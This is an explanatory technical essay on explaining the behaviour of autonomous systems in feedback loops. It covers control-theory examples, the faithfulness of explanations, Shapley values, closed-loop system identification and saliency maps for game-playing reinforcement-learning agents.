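# Explaining autonomous systems that act in a feedback loop

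## What a feedback loop is and what there is to explain in one

In a feedback loop, a system's output changes its later input. For example, a thermostat switches on a boiler, the boiler warms the room, and the thermostat then measures the temperature it helped to change. Cruise control, autopilots, warehouse robots and self-driving cars also work this way, as do software agents that run a command and read the result before choosing the next one.

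Explainable AI is the research field that tries to explain to people why a machine-learning system did what it did. Most of its methods were developed for simpler models that take in one photograph or one loan application, return one answer and stop. The same methods can be applied to a system in a loop, such as a self-driving car, because the neural network inside the car also takes in numbers and returns numbers. It is harder to tell whether the resulting explanation of the car's behaviour is true, and that depends a good deal on what one wanted explained.

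### The parts of a loop

The *policy*, which control engineers call the controller, is the part of the system that turns observations into actions. The *environment*, which they call the plant, is everything that the actions affect and that the observations come from. The environment can include parts of the machine itself. For example, a robot's motors usually belong to the environment because the policy can send them commands but cannot set their motion directly.

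The *state* is the condition of the environment at one moment, in as much detail as its future depends on. The policy rarely receives all of it. What reaches the policy is an *observation*, such as a laser scan of the road ahead. Many policies also use a *hidden state*, something they carry over from the previous step: a running total in a simple controller, a list of numbers in a recurrent neural network. Two equations then describe the loop:

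s(t+1) = f( s(t), a(t), disturbance )

a(t) = policy( observation(t), hidden state )

Here s(t) is the state at step t, a(t) is the action, and the disturbance is any outside influence, such as wind or another driver. The observation at step t depends on s(t), so each action affects the observation that the next action is based on. In *Explaining Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Actual Causality*, Elimelech, Yaacov and colleagues (2026) write the same loop in continuous time for a simulated car that a neural network steers past obstacles, with a third equation for the laser scanner. They treat only the network as a black box and use a simple, known model of steering for the car's motion, but where the car ends up depends on all three equations.

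One run of the loop produces a *trajectory*, the sequence of states, observations and actions from start to finish. Many policies come from reinforcement learning, a training method in which the environment also returns a number, the reward, after every action. The *return* is the sum of these rewards, usually with later ones discounted:

G(t) = R(t+1) + γ R(t+2) + γ² R(t+3) + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. Training pushes the policy towards actions with a high expected return, so a sensible action may bring no reward until much later in the run.

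### Open loop and closed loop

A boiler on a timer is an open-loop system. It heats for an hour whatever the temperature of the room, because the timer receives no information about the room. *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) describes an open loop as components connected in series or in parallel, and a closed loop as one in which an output returns as an input to one of the components. A system can have memory and still be open-loop. For example, a bank might retrain its lending model on every applicant's repayment record, whatever the model decided about that applicant. The loop closes if the bank sees repayment records only from people it lent to, because the model's decisions then determine its own future training data.

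Feedback makes a system's behaviour harder to predict. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) explains that one can derive the behaviour of components connected in series quite easily from the behaviour of each. For components connected in a feedback loop, one can derive it exactly only in special cases, such as when the components are linear, and otherwise engineers mostly have to simulate. So even with a perfect description of a car's policy, one still has to work out what the car will do on the road.

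### A car in a steady crosswind

A small linear example shows the whole mechanism. A car drives along a straight lane while a steady wind of strength d = 1 pushes it to the right. Let y(t) be the car's sideways offset from the middle of the lane and u(t) its steering correction, with negative values meaning left. The car starts with no correction, u(0) = 0, and from then on:

y(t) = u(t−1) + d

u(t) = u(t−1) − 0.5 y(t)

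The upper equation is the environment and the lower one is the policy. The observation is y(t), and the hidden state is the previous correction u(t−1). (A real car's offset would build up over time; the example leaves that out.)

| Step t | Offset y(t) | Correction u(t) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | −0.75 |
| 3 | 0.25 | −0.875 |
| 4 | 0.125 | −0.9375 |
| 5 | 0.0625 | −0.96875 |
| later | tends to 0 | tends to −1 |

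Substituting one equation into the other gives y(t+1) = u(t−1) − 0.5 y(t) + d = 0.5 y(t). The offset halves at every step, and the correction approaches the value that cancels the wind.

The policy contains no value for the wind, but if the wind rises to 2, the same rule brings the correction to −2. An open-loop car with a preset correction of −1 would stay in the middle of the lane in a wind of 1, but would drive permanently one unit off centre in a wind of 2.

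The policy eliminates the offset because it has memory. Unrolled, it sets the correction to minus half the sum of all offsets so far, which control engineers call integral action. According to FBSwiki's *Introduction*, a summary of the opening chapter of a control textbook, integral action ensures that the error is zero once the system has settled, whereas a correction proportional to the current error does not ensure this on its own. If the car in the example steers without memory, using u(t) = −0.5 y(t), it settles two thirds of a unit to the right.

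### What one may want explained

"Why did the car do that?" can be any of at least five questions, and a correct answer to one may be wrong for another.

A person may ask about one action, such as why the car steered at −0.75 in step 2, or about the outcome of the run, such as why the car ended up in the middle of its lane. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) separates the two questions with the example of a car that follows road signs. At the first junction the sign points right and the car turns right, but the left turn leads to the destination by a route of the same length. The sign explains the turn but has no influence on the distance travelled. Similarly, changing the factor in the crosswind car's policy from 0.5 to 0.4 changes every correction in the table, but the final offset is still 0. The choice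 of outcome matters, because the sum of the offsets over the whole run does change, from 2 to 2.5.

A forecast of the outcome needs its own explanation. The forecast may come from an engineer or from a value function, the part of many reinforcement-learning systems that estimates future return. In the road-sign example, the signs also give distances. The car ignores them, but an onlooker could use them to predict how long the trip will take. The distances would then explain the onlooker's forecast but not the car's driving. The two explanations are easy to confuse in practice. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2023), the earlier conference version of the same work, showed that credit scores computed on a value function explain the function's predictions, not how well the agent performs.

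Failures are a separate kind of thing to explain because the explanation starts from a requirement that the run violated. Elimelech and colleagues ask why a particular track led their car to crash, and look for the answer among the obstacles rather than inside the network. If the crosswind car's lane ends 0.8 units from the middle, the car leaves the lane in step 1, before the policy has had any offset to correct. An explanation that focuses on how the policy weighs its inputs would not show why the car left the lane.

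Finally, one may want an explanation of the whole policy. The crosswind car's policy can be stated in one sentence, which is to steer against half the sum of all past offsets. Nobody can do this for a neural network with millions of weights, so researchers try to construct a readable substitute. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) covers more than 250 papers and sorts methods by whether they explain the policy, a particular sequence of interactions or a particular action. This scheme helps readers find a method, but it does not separate an outcome from a forecast of it, which is one of the most important distinctions for a system in a loop.

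### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation is *faithful* to the degree that it matches what actually produced the behaviour, and *plausible* to the degree that it convinces a reader. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) made this distinction for language-processing models in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, and it applies directly to feedback loops. By step 10, the crosswind car is about 0.002 units off centre and steers left at −0.999. "It steers left because it has drifted right" sounds plausible but is almost entirely false, because the current drift contributes about a thousandth of the correction and the rest comes from memory.

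Jacovi and Goldberg worry most about explanations that convince without being faithful. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation to be the model's reasoning. They also show that an explanation can help its users without being faithful. A system could highlight random meaningful words whenever the model is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Users would learn when to trust the model and would do better at their task, although the highlighting has nothing to do with how the model decides. Jacovi and Goldberg would also keep human judgement out of tests of faithfulness, because a person who could see whether an explanation matches the model would already understand the model.

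Researchers can't look up a network's reasoning, so they test proxies instead. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that these proxies rest on different assumptions and may capture different aspects of faithfulness. *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (2023) objects that existing tests of written explanations look only at the model's outputs, and so measure whether those outputs agree with one another rather than whether the explanation is faithful. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) adopts a blunter check from earlier work. It randomises the model's weights to see whether the explanation changes, since an explanation that stays the same explained nothing about the model.

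An explanation simpler than the model has to lose something, so it cannot be perfectly faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, asking whether an explanation is faithful enough for a particular model, task and region of inputs. In a feedback loop, the policy's actions help determine which inputs it will meet, so the region over which an explanation has to hold depends on the behaviour it is meant to explain.

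### Three families of input-output explanation

Input-output explanations rely only on how a model's output changes with its input. Many are *attributions*, which score each input feature by its contribution to the output.

Saliency methods obtain such scores by measuring how sensitive the output is to each part of the input. The gradient version takes the derivative of the output with respect to each input. The perturbation version blanks out or alters a piece of the input and records how much the output changes. For the crosswind policy, the gradient is −0.5 for the offset and 1 for the remembered correction at every step in the table, whether the car is a full unit off or nearly centred. For images, the scores form a heat map over the pixels. A common test of a heat map is to erase the highest-scoring parts of the input and see whether the decision changes. Jacovi and Goldberg point out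 that this test assumes the parts contribute independently.

Shapley values come from cooperative game theory. Players jointly earn a payoff, and Lloyd Shapley asked in 1953 how to divide the credit among them. His answer for player i is

φ(i) = Σ [ |C|! (n − |C| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(C ∪ {i}) − v(C) ]

where the sum runs over every group C of players that leaves out i, |C| is the size of the group, n is the number of players in all, and v(C) is the payoff the group earns by itself. Put differently, the players arrive in random order and φ(i) is the average amount that i adds on arrival. Beechey and colleagues illustrate it with a parliament of 100 seats in which two parties hold 49 each and a third holds 2. Any two parties make a majority and no party has one alone, so each gets a credit of one third. Shapley proved that no other formula meets four conditions at once: the credits add up to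 the payoff beyond what the empty group earns, interchangeable players get equal credit, a player who never adds anything gets none, and when one adds two games together the credits add up too.

To explain a model, researchers let the feature values be the players and let v(C) be the model's output when only the features in C are known. This requires an assumption, because a model has no defined output when part of its input is missing. The crosswind car's first correction is −0.5, while its average correction over a long run is close to −1. The formula must divide the difference of +0.5 between the offset, which is 1, and the remembered correction, which is 0. One convention fills in a missing feature from its overall distribution, whatever the other feature is. This gives the remembered correction +1 and the offset −0.5. Another convention uses only values that occur together with the known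 feature. In a steady wind either value determines the other, so each gets +0.25. The offset's credit therefore changes sign between the conventions, even though the policy, the moment and the formula are the same. The first convention's calculation also pairs an offset of 1 with a remembered correction of −1, a combination that in this loop only a wind of 2 could produce. Beechey and colleagues mention such impossible combinations as a known drawback of that convention whenever features depend on each other.

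Another approach replaces the opaque model with a surrogate model, a simpler one that imitates it. LIME, one of the best-known methods, fits a simple model to the original's outputs near a single input. Other methods train a decision tree or a set of rules to imitate the original across all its inputs; when the original is a policy, the imitation is called a *surrogate policy*. Half of the 34 surrogate-policy works that Saulières lists use decision trees. The usual measure of success is fidelity, the share of inputs on which the imitation gives the same answer as the original. It is calculated one decision at a time, on inputs that have already been collected.

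Researchers designed all three families for a fixed map from an input x to an output f(x). LIME and SHAP, the standard software method for Shapley values, began as ways to explain classifiers, and *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* (2026) reports that explanation methods are still relatively uncommon for time series in science and engineering. A policy at a single instant is such a map, even if it has a memory. For this reason, *From Features to Actions* (Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues, 2026) counts recurrent models as static when they are judged by a single prediction. Over a whole run, however, the policy's earlier outputs partly determine x. If the crosswind car had read an offset of 0 in step 2, it would have kept its correction at −0.5 and been 0.5 units off in step 3. Editing the step 2 reading in a recording of the run would leave the step 3 offset at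 0.25. A heat map, a set of credits or a decision tree can describe f accurately without showing this difference. This raises the question of which statements about a loop such methods can support.

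## What recorded inputs and outputs reveal about a controller

People who want to explain a machine's behaviour often have only a log of it. For example, an accident investigator may have a car's recorded offsets and steering corrections but no access to the software that chose the corrections. When the system is in a feedback loop, inferring the policy from how the corrections vary with the offsets can give an answer of the wrong size or sign, or suggest that the two are unconnected.

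The log of the crosswind car already shows the difficulty. Every row fits the car's real policy, u(t) = u(t−1) − 0.5 y(t). Every row also fits a different policy:

u(t) = −1 + 0.5 y(t)

This policy has no memory, and it steers further to the right the further right the car has drifted. As long as the wind stays at 1 and the car starts with no correction, the two policies produce exactly the same log, so no statistical method can use that log to tell them apart. If the wind is 2, the real car still returns to the middle of its lane, while a car with the memoryless policy stays two units to the right and makes no correction.

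### A controller whose input and output do not correlate

One would expect a log with changing wind to tell us more. Kennaway (2013), in *When causation does not imply correlation*, simulated such a case. In the notation used so far, his system is

du/dt = −100 y(t)

y(t) = u(t) + d(t)

This is a continuous version of the crosswind car. The disturbance d varies smoothly and randomly on a timescale of about a second, with a standard deviation of 1. The controller reacts in about a hundredth of a second. Kennaway simulated the loop for 1,000 seconds and calculated the correlations.

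| Pair of signals | Direct causal link? | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Input y and output u | Yes | 0.002 |
| Disturbance d and input y | Yes | 0.043 |
| Disturbance d and output u | No, only through y | −0.999 |

Kennaway counts any correlation below about 0.05 as indistinguishable from zero in a run of this length. By that standard, the controller's output is uncorrelated with the only signal that drives it, but almost perfectly correlated with a disturbance it never senses.

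The −0.999 is a sign of good control. The controller keeps y close to 0, so u has to stay close to −d whatever d does. The 0.002 comes from the controller's memory. Since u is an accumulated sum of past inputs, y is proportional to the rate at which u changes, and a bounded signal does not correlate with its own rate of change. For any signal x that ends an interval at the value where it began,

∫ x (dx/dt) dt = ½ x(end)² − ½ x(start)² = 0

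The calculation does not use the gain of 100, so the correlation would still be zero with a different gain. Recording a longer log would only confirm this.

This is a problem for causal discovery, the branch of statistics that tries to infer causes from data. Many of its methods rely on the causal faithfulness assumption that causally connected variables are also statistically dependent. (This is unrelated to whether an explanation is faithful.) The usual defence of the assumption is that a dependence could disappear only if several causal paths happened to cancel exactly, and that the slightest change in any of them would restore it. Kennaway's system involves no such coincidence, since there is a single direct link from y to u. The disturbance's effect on y is nearly cancelled because cancelling it is the controller's function.

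Low correlations can also occur when a controller doesn't integrate, as many policies don't. Kennaway also simulated a proportional controller, with the integration moved into the environment. The controller calculates its output directly from its input and a reference value, yet the output's correlation is only −0.041 with the input and 0.034 with the reference. The output correlates perfectly with the difference between them. An analyst who thought to subtract one from the other would find the rule at once, provided both had been measured precisely enough to preserve the small difference.

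The same is true of the integrating controller. In the crosswind log, the change in the correction divided by the current offset is −0.5 in every row. So a log can contain evidence of the policy even when correlations don't reveal it. But the analyst has to guess the right form of rule, and a wrong guess can fit just as well, as the rival policy above did. The log also has to be detailed and accurate. Kennaway shows that sampling a randomly varying signal too slowly hides its relation to its rate of change from every statistical measure, not only correlation.

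Unrecorded disturbances cause a similar problem. In the integrating system, u + d equals y exactly. When Kennaway left a tenth of the disturbance's variance out of the record, the correlation between y and the recorded version of u + d fell from 1 to 0.132. The missing part had a standard deviation of 0.318, compared with 0.046 for y. A better controller keeps y smaller, so such omissions obscure it more easily.

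### Fitting a policy to the log

Instead of calculating correlations, an analyst may assume a simple form for the policy and estimate its gain by regression. Suppose the policy multiplies its observation by C and adds some variation n of its own, and the environment multiplies the action by P and adds a disturbance d:

u = C y + n

y = P u + d

Here n might be exploration noise, a driver's hand on the wheel or an input that nobody logged. Let n and d be independent, each with an average of zero. Substituting one equation into the other gives

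y = (P n + d) / (1 − PC)

u = (n + C d) / (1 − PC)

The regression slope of u on y is the average of u y* divided by the average of |y|². The factor 1 − PC drops out of the ratio, and the products of n and d average to zero. If N and D are the powers (mean squares) of n and d, what remains is

slope = (C D + P* N) / (D + |P|² N)

The asterisk marks a complex conjugate, which engineers need when they calculate the slope separately for each frequency. For real numbers, P* equals P.

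The slope is a weighted average of C and 1/P, with weights D and |P|² N. If the policy adds nothing of its own, N = 0 and the slope is C, the policy the analyst wanted to measure. If there is no disturbance, D = 0 and the slope is 1/P, so the analyst has mistaken the inverse of the environment's response to actions for the policy.

For P = 2 and C = −10, the slope changes as follows:

| Disturbance power D | Policy's own variation N | Estimated policy gain |
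|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −10 |
| 1 | 0.1 | −7 |
| 1 | 1 | −1.6 |
| 1 | 5 | 0 |
| 1 | 25 | about +0.40 |
| 0 | any | +0.5 |

The real gain is −10 in every row. At N = 5, a reader of the regression would conclude that the controller ignores its observations, and at N = 25 that it pushes in the direction of its errors. A longer log makes these estimates more precise but does not reduce their bias.

A deterministic neural network adds no noise, but it avoids the problem only if the log contains everything the network uses. A missing camera feed or an unlogged hidden state would affect u much as n does. An unlogged hidden state is worse than independent noise because it depends on past disturbances, which violates the assumption that n and d are independent.

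Engineers usually know the controller and want to learn about the environment instead. The algebra is symmetrical, so their estimates have the corresponding bias. Enqvist, in *Modeling and Learning for Dynamical Systems, Lecture 10*, gives the formula for spectral analysis, a standard method of estimating a system's response at each frequency. It is the formula above with policy and environment exchanged, apart from the usual convention of subtracting the feedback. (The denominator on his slide has a minus sign where the algebra gives a plus.) The textbook *Adaptive Control* (2024) describes the extreme case, in which noise is large compared with the test signal and the estimated environment approaches the negative inverse of the controller.

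### The behavioural illusion

An analyst could also leave y out and look at how the system responds to outside events, such as gusts of wind. Without the variation n, the equations above give

u = [ C / (1 − PC) ] × d

With P = 2, a policy gain of −10 produces a response of −0.476 per unit of disturbance, and a gain of −100 produces −0.498. Both are close to −1/P, which is −0.5, so making the policy ten times stronger changes the response by less than 5 per cent. If P rises from 2 to 4 while the policy gain stays at −10, the response nearly halves, to −0.244.

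Powers (1978) wrote *Quantitative Analysis of Purposive Systems* for psychologists who vary a stimulus, measure an animal's response and take the relation between the two for a property of the animal. He called this mistake the behavioural illusion. His example is a bird whose eyes are fixed in its head, so it turns its head to follow a bug. The head keeps up so well that the bug's image hardly moves across the retina, which leaves very little stimulus to trigger a precisely calibrated turn. The relation between the bug's movement and the bird's turn is precise because a turn of one degree cancels one degree of the bug's movement. Any nervous system that keeps the image centred will produce the same relation.

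Powers applies the same reasoning to experiments in which an animal gets one food pellet for every n presses of a lever. If the animal keeps its rate of food constant, its rate of pressing must be proportional to n, and Powers says that experimenters do observe this. One can predict this without knowing how the animal decides when to press. The result shows only that the animal controls its rate of food, and the level it maintains.

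The illusion depends on a high loop gain, the product PC. In his experiments with human subjects, Powers estimated that the loop gain was typically −30 or stronger. At −30, the response differs from that of a perfect controller by about 3 per cent. The recorded data would reveal more about a weak controller, because the 1 in the denominator would no longer be negligible.

The statement "the car steers half a unit to the left for every unit of wind" can therefore be accurate and useful for forecasting, as long as the environment stays the same. It is wrong only if read as a description of the policy.

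### Disturbing the loop on purpose

System identification is the branch of engineering that builds models of machines and processes from measurements. Lennart Ljung, Torsten Söderström and others have studied data from feedback loops since the 1970s, and Ljung returned to the subject with Urban Forssell in *Closed-loop identification revisited* (1999). Engineers often have to use such data because, as Enqvist points out, they can't switch off the feedback of an unstable system, and interrupting normal operation for an experiment may cost too much.

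Their main remedy is external excitation: adding a test signal r that the experimenter chooses and that is independent of n and d. To learn about an unknown policy, one has to add it on the environment's side, for instance by pushing the car sideways with a known force. The second equation becomes y = P u + d + r. The average response to r no longer contains n or d:

response of y to r = 1 / (1 − PC)

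response of u to r = C / (1 − PC)

Dividing the lower line by the upper one gives exactly C. Engineers call this a *joint input-output* method because it treats the observation and the action as two outputs of one system driven by r.

Good controllers are difficult to study because the estimate of C is found by dividing by the response of y, which they keep small. The division is −0.476 / 0.0476 for C = −10 and −0.498 / 0.00498 for C = −100, so nearly all the difference between the two policies is in the response of y. If someone measures that response 0.005 too high, the first estimate moves from −10 to about −9, but the second moves from −100 to about −50. Abdalmoaty and Smith (2024), in *Small Noise Analysis of Non-Parametric Closed-Loop Identification*, derive the equivalent result for estimates of the environment and find that all three of the usual methods are inaccurate at the frequencies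 where control works well.

The *indirect* method measures only one of the responses and uses knowledge of the other component to work out the rest. If the environment P is known and T is the measured response of the action to r, then

C = T / (1 + PT)

With P = 2 and T = −0.476, this gives −10. If the measured response is −0.49, an error of 3 per cent, it gives −24.5. Engineers normally use the method in reverse, using a known controller to estimate the system it controls. Enqvist notes that this turns the task into an open-loop problem that any standard technique can handle, but that any error in the supposedly known controller, such as an overlooked limit on its output, makes the result less accurate. *On Frequency Response Function Identification for Advanced Motion Control* (2020) compares the approaches for precision machines that must run under feedback for safety. Fitting the machine's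 inputs and outputs as if there were no loop gave a significantly biased result, while the indirect estimate was unbiased because the test signal was independent of the noise.

The *direct* method fits the recorded inputs and outputs as if there were no loop, but adds a careful model of the noise. It can work because an action in a real loop takes time to affect the observations, a delay that the regression formula above ignores. If the policy's variation n is independent from one step to the next, the part of n in the current action can't have affected the current observation. If n persists, as when a driver leans on the wheel for several seconds, it has already changed the current observation through earlier actions and is still present in the current action. The noise model has to account for this persistence.

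Enqvist illustrates the point with 10,000 samples from one loop, where a model with the right structure for the system gave a biased estimate until its noise model also had the right structure. The direct method is attractive for logs from an unfamiliar machine because it needs no knowledge of the component at the other end of the loop. However, *From closed-loop identification to dynamic networks* shows that the method's estimates no longer converge to the true system when the sensors are noisy or when the disturbances at different points in the loop are correlated. Either can easily happen in a car.

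A good noise model is of no use if the log lacks the necessary information. Pelckmans (2010), in *System Identification, Lecture 8*, gives an example in which the environment follows y(t) + a y(t−1) = b u(t−1) + e(t), where e is noise, and the controller is u(t) = −f y(t). Putting the controller into the first equation gives

y(t) = −(a + b f) y(t−1) + e(t)

The data depend on a and b only through the combination a + b f, so adding f γ to the estimate of a and subtracting γ from the estimate of b leaves the fit unchanged for any γ. Pelckmans suggests either adding an external signal or switching the controller between two values of f. Switching gives two equations for the two unknowns.

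In the crosswind car example, the policy is unknown, so we would change the environment instead of switching the controller. A single run in a wind of 2 would rule out the memoryless rival policy.

Most of this theory assumes linear systems, but drones and robot arms are nonlinear. *Neural Closed-Loop Identification of Nonlinear Systems with Stability and Generalization Guarantees* (Meroi, Boroujeni and colleagues, 2026) extends the indirect method with neural networks. Its model of the environment contains an exact copy of the controller, connected in feedback with a trainable network that must be stable. Meroi, Boroujeni and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions on the controller, this model can represent every environment the controller can stabilise and no others, so training can never produce a model that becomes unstable when connected to the real controller. In their experiments,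 the method identified unstable systems on which less constrained models diverged, and it did better than direct methods when the test signal was weak.

The method of Meroi and colleagues has two limits for explanation. The classical proof that estimates converge to the truth carries over only to the linear case, and the method needs to be given the controller, which is what an outside investigator is trying to identify. An earlier conference version, *Neural Identification of Feedback-Stabilized Nonlinear Systems* (2025), uses the known controller in the same way to remove the correlation between input and noise. If the roles of the controller and the system it controls were reversed, learning about a driver would require an accurate simulator of the road.

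### Causal methods that allow cycles

The classical theory of causal discovery excludes loops, but researchers have since extended it to include them. Kennaway argues that no such extension can work for control systems, because each makes an assumption that excludes them. One method, for example, requires the coefficient on a variable's own previous value to be below 1. In an integrating controller that coefficient is exactly 1, as it is for u(t−1) in the crosswind car's policy.

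*Causality and independence in perfectly adapted dynamical systems* (Blom and Mooij, 2021) studies *perfect adaptation*, in which a variable reacts to a lasting change and then returns to its old value. One example is a bathtub with the tap running. If someone widens the drain, more water flows out for a while, and the level falls until the outflow again matches the inflow. At equilibrium, the size of the drain affects the water level but not the outflow.

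In systems without loops, causal discovery uses one graph to show both which variables are independent and what would happen if someone intervened. Blom and Mooij use a separate graph for each purpose, and construct both by working out the order in which the system's equations can be solved. The standard rule for reading independences off a graph can fail when the relations in a loop are nonlinear, so they also describe a weaker rule for graphs with cycles, called σ-separation.

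Applied to the crosswind car, their procedure sets u(t) equal to u(t−1) at equilibrium, which reduces the policy's equation to 0.5 y = 0. This equation fixes the offset at 0 and no longer contains the action. The environment's equation, y = u + d, then fixes the action at −d. The resulting graph has a path from the wind to the action but none from the wind to the offset, which matches the pattern in Kennaway's correlations. It also explains the behavioural illusion, since the environment's equation determines the policy's action at equilibrium.

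This explains the misleading data but does not recover the policy from them. Blom and Mooij warn that the arrows standard algorithms find in such data may not show the direction of causation. To detect perfect adaptation, they recommend changing an input and recording the temporary reaction. If that isn't possible, they combine equilibrium data with an experiment in which the intervention changes a known equation. *Cyclic Causal Discovery from Continuous Equilibrium Data* (2013) reaches a similar conclusion using measurements of proteins in a signalling network. The data contain feedback and several apparent violations of causal faithfulness, but the paper considers causal discovery feasible because some of the measurements come from interventions.

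Kennaway also accepts that interventions can reveal causes that correlations hide, so the two sides are closer on this point than they first appear. He describes a test, which he credits to Powers, for finding an unknown controller. The experimenter disturbs a variable in a way that should change it. If the variable barely moves, and something else changes in a way that opposes the disturbance, the variable is probably under control.

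Interventions in a loop still need care. In Kennaway's example, a candle placed next to a thermostat causes it to turn down the heating, and the rest of the room gets colder. Someone who doesn't know about the thermostat might conclude that candles cool rooms. To force a controlled variable to a fixed value, the experimenter has to overpower the controller, which then operates in a state that may be nothing like normal use.

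### Querying the network directly

The strongest objection is that the developers of an autonomous system don't need to infer its policy from a log, because they have the trained network. They can disconnect it from the car, give it any observation and read off the action. Kennaway directs his warning mainly at biological, psychological and social systems, which may contain unknown controllers, and he grants that an artificial controller of known design is easier to study.

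The reply is correct about the policy. Disconnecting the network stops its action from affecting its next observation. This sets P = 0 in the regression formula, which leaves C D / D = C however large N is. The behavioural illusion also disappears, because the experimenter varies the network's actual input instead of a disturbance that the loop cancels. For the crosswind car, one query rules out the rival policy. Given an offset of 0 and a remembered correction of 0, the real policy returns 0 and the rival returns −1. Many explanation methods consist of queries like this.

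An outside investigator or the victim of an accident may not have direct access to the controller. Even developers who have access need the log to find out what happened in a particular run. They can query the network to see what it would do with a given observation and hidden state, but they need a record of which observation and hidden state it had at the time. A neural network also has no single gain C. Its sensitivity varies with the input, so the queries have to cover the inputs that the loop actually produces.

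The same policy can also produce opposite behaviour in different environments. With C = −10 and P = 2, the corrections oppose the disturbance and keep the car near the middle of its lane. If a mechanic has connected the steering backwards, P is −2, and the policy drives the car further and further off the road. The network returns −10 when queried in both cases.

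## Explaining one action by what the policy sees at that moment

A policy without memory is the simplest network to query because it chooses its action from the current observation alone. Explaining one of its actions means finding which parts of that observation affected the choice. This looks like the problem that saliency maps address for image classifiers.

Much of the research uses reinforcement-learning systems, or agents, that play Atari video games. The agent's neural network receives the pixels on the screen, often as a stack of the last few frames because a single frame doesn't show which way a ball is moving. The network outputs a score for each joystick action.

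### Gradients and blurs

The first saliency maps for agents used gradients, a version that researchers call Jacobian saliency. If f(x) is the score of the chosen action and x(i) is one pixel, then

saliency of pixel i = ∂f(x) / ∂x(i)

Gradient saliency maps have a precise meaning, but in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017) found them hard to read. They argue that this is because changing an image along the gradient tends to lead away from realistic images. A derivative also describes only tiny changes. If a car brakes for any obstacle within 10 metres, the derivative of its braking with respect to distance is zero at 5 metres, even though the obstacle is the whole reason it is braking.

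Rosynski, Kirchner and Valdenegro-Toro (2020), in *Are Gradient-based Saliency Maps Useful in Deep Reinforcement Learning?*, defend gradients as a debugging tool. They also found plain gradients too noisy, but got stable maps from guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative gradients as it works back through the network. The maps led them to two programming errors in a network whose game scores had looked fine. This is good evidence that such maps can help a developer, but weaker evidence that the maps show what an agent relies on, because Rosynski and colleagues judged that by eye, on two games.

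Greydanus and colleagues replaced the derivative with a visible change. They blur the frame around one location and measure how much the network's output changes:

I′ = I ⊙ (1 − M) + A ⊙ M

S = ½ ‖ π(I) − π(I′) ‖²

I is the current frame, A is a blurred copy of it, and M is a mask that is strongest at the chosen location and fades to 0 around it. The symbol ⊙ means multiplying pixel by pixel. π stands for the logits, the raw scores of all the actions before the network turns them into probabilities. Repeating this every five pixels produces the map. (Their agents also had a memory, but they blurred only the current frame.)

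Researchers trained an agent that beat the built-in opponent at Pong over 95 per cent of the time. From watching it play, they thought it lured the opponent to the bottom of the screen and then aimed high. But while the agent lined up the shot, the saliency map highlighted little except the agent's paddle, and didn't highlight even the ball. They concluded that the agent had learned a fixed series of moves that worked against this opponent.

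To check the method, Greydanus and colleagues trained agents on frames with "hint pixels" that encoded an expert's next move. The maps highlighted those pixels. In a survey of 31 students, the share who thought the hint-reading agent had the more robust strategy fell from 48 to 26 per cent after they saw the maps. In *A Differentiable Atari VCS*, Maier, Bayer and Krauss (2026) point out that this is the only case in which Greydanus and colleagues verified their maps, and that they had built in the correct answer themselves.

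### Which action the map explains

The formula above adds up the changes in all the actions' scores, although the user has usually asked about one action. Iyer and colleagues (2018) proposed a more specific measure, object saliency. As Saulières describes it, their software finds whole objects in the image by template matching, comparing parts of the image with stored pictures of the objects. It then masks an object and calculates

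S = Q(s, â) − Q(s′, â)

Q(s, a) is the network's estimate of the return from taking action a in state s, â is the action it chose, and s′ is the state without the object.

Puri, Verma and colleagues (2019), in *Explain Your Move*, argue that this still gives credit to features that affect every action equally. Their method, SARFA, first converts the estimates into relative preferences:

P(s, â) = exp Q(s, â) / Σ exp Q(s, a)

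Δp = P(s, â) − P(s′, â)

It then calculates the same kind of preferences among the remaining actions only, and measures how much the change has disturbed them with the Kullback–Leibler divergence D, which is 0 if nothing has changed. The final score is the harmonic mean of Δp and K:

K = 1 / (1 + D)

S = 2 K Δp / (K + Δp)

To see how the measures differ, suppose a car's network estimates a return of 2 for braking and 1 each for swerving left and right, so the car brakes. We hide one feature at a time and, for the blur formula, treat the estimates as the raw scores.

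| Hidden feature | New estimates (brake, left, right) | All-action score | Object saliency | SARFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel gauge | 1, 0, 0 | 1.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Pedestrian ahead | 0, 1, 1 | 2 | 2 | 0.59 |
| Parked car on the left | 2, 3, 1 | 2 | 0 | 0.46 |

The fuel gauge affects how well the trip will go but not what the car should do now, and only SARFA gives it a score of 0. The parked car is a harder case because it is part of the reason for braking. Without it, the self-driving car would swerve left. Yet its object saliency is 0, because removing it does not change the estimate for braking. SARFA ranks it below the pedestrian because Puri and colleagues deliberately discount effects on other actions. That is reasonable for explaining why the car braked at all, but less so for explaining why it braked instead of swerving.

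Puri and colleagues gave forty chess players fifteen puzzles, with or without a map meant to show which pieces mattered to a chess engine's move. The players solved 72 per cent with SARFA maps, 57 per cent with no map, 41 per cent with maps made by Greydanus's method and 25 per cent with object saliency. The paper's text calls object saliency marginally better than no map, which these figures contradict. The study shows that SARFA's maps help people solve puzzles, but not that they are faithful to the engine, because highlighting the pieces that matter to the puzzle would help players whatever the engine had calculated.

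### Shapley credits for a choice of action

Shapley values can also divide the credit for an action among the features of the observation. The payoff v(C) is then the probability that the policy chooses the action, averaged over the possible values of the features outside C.

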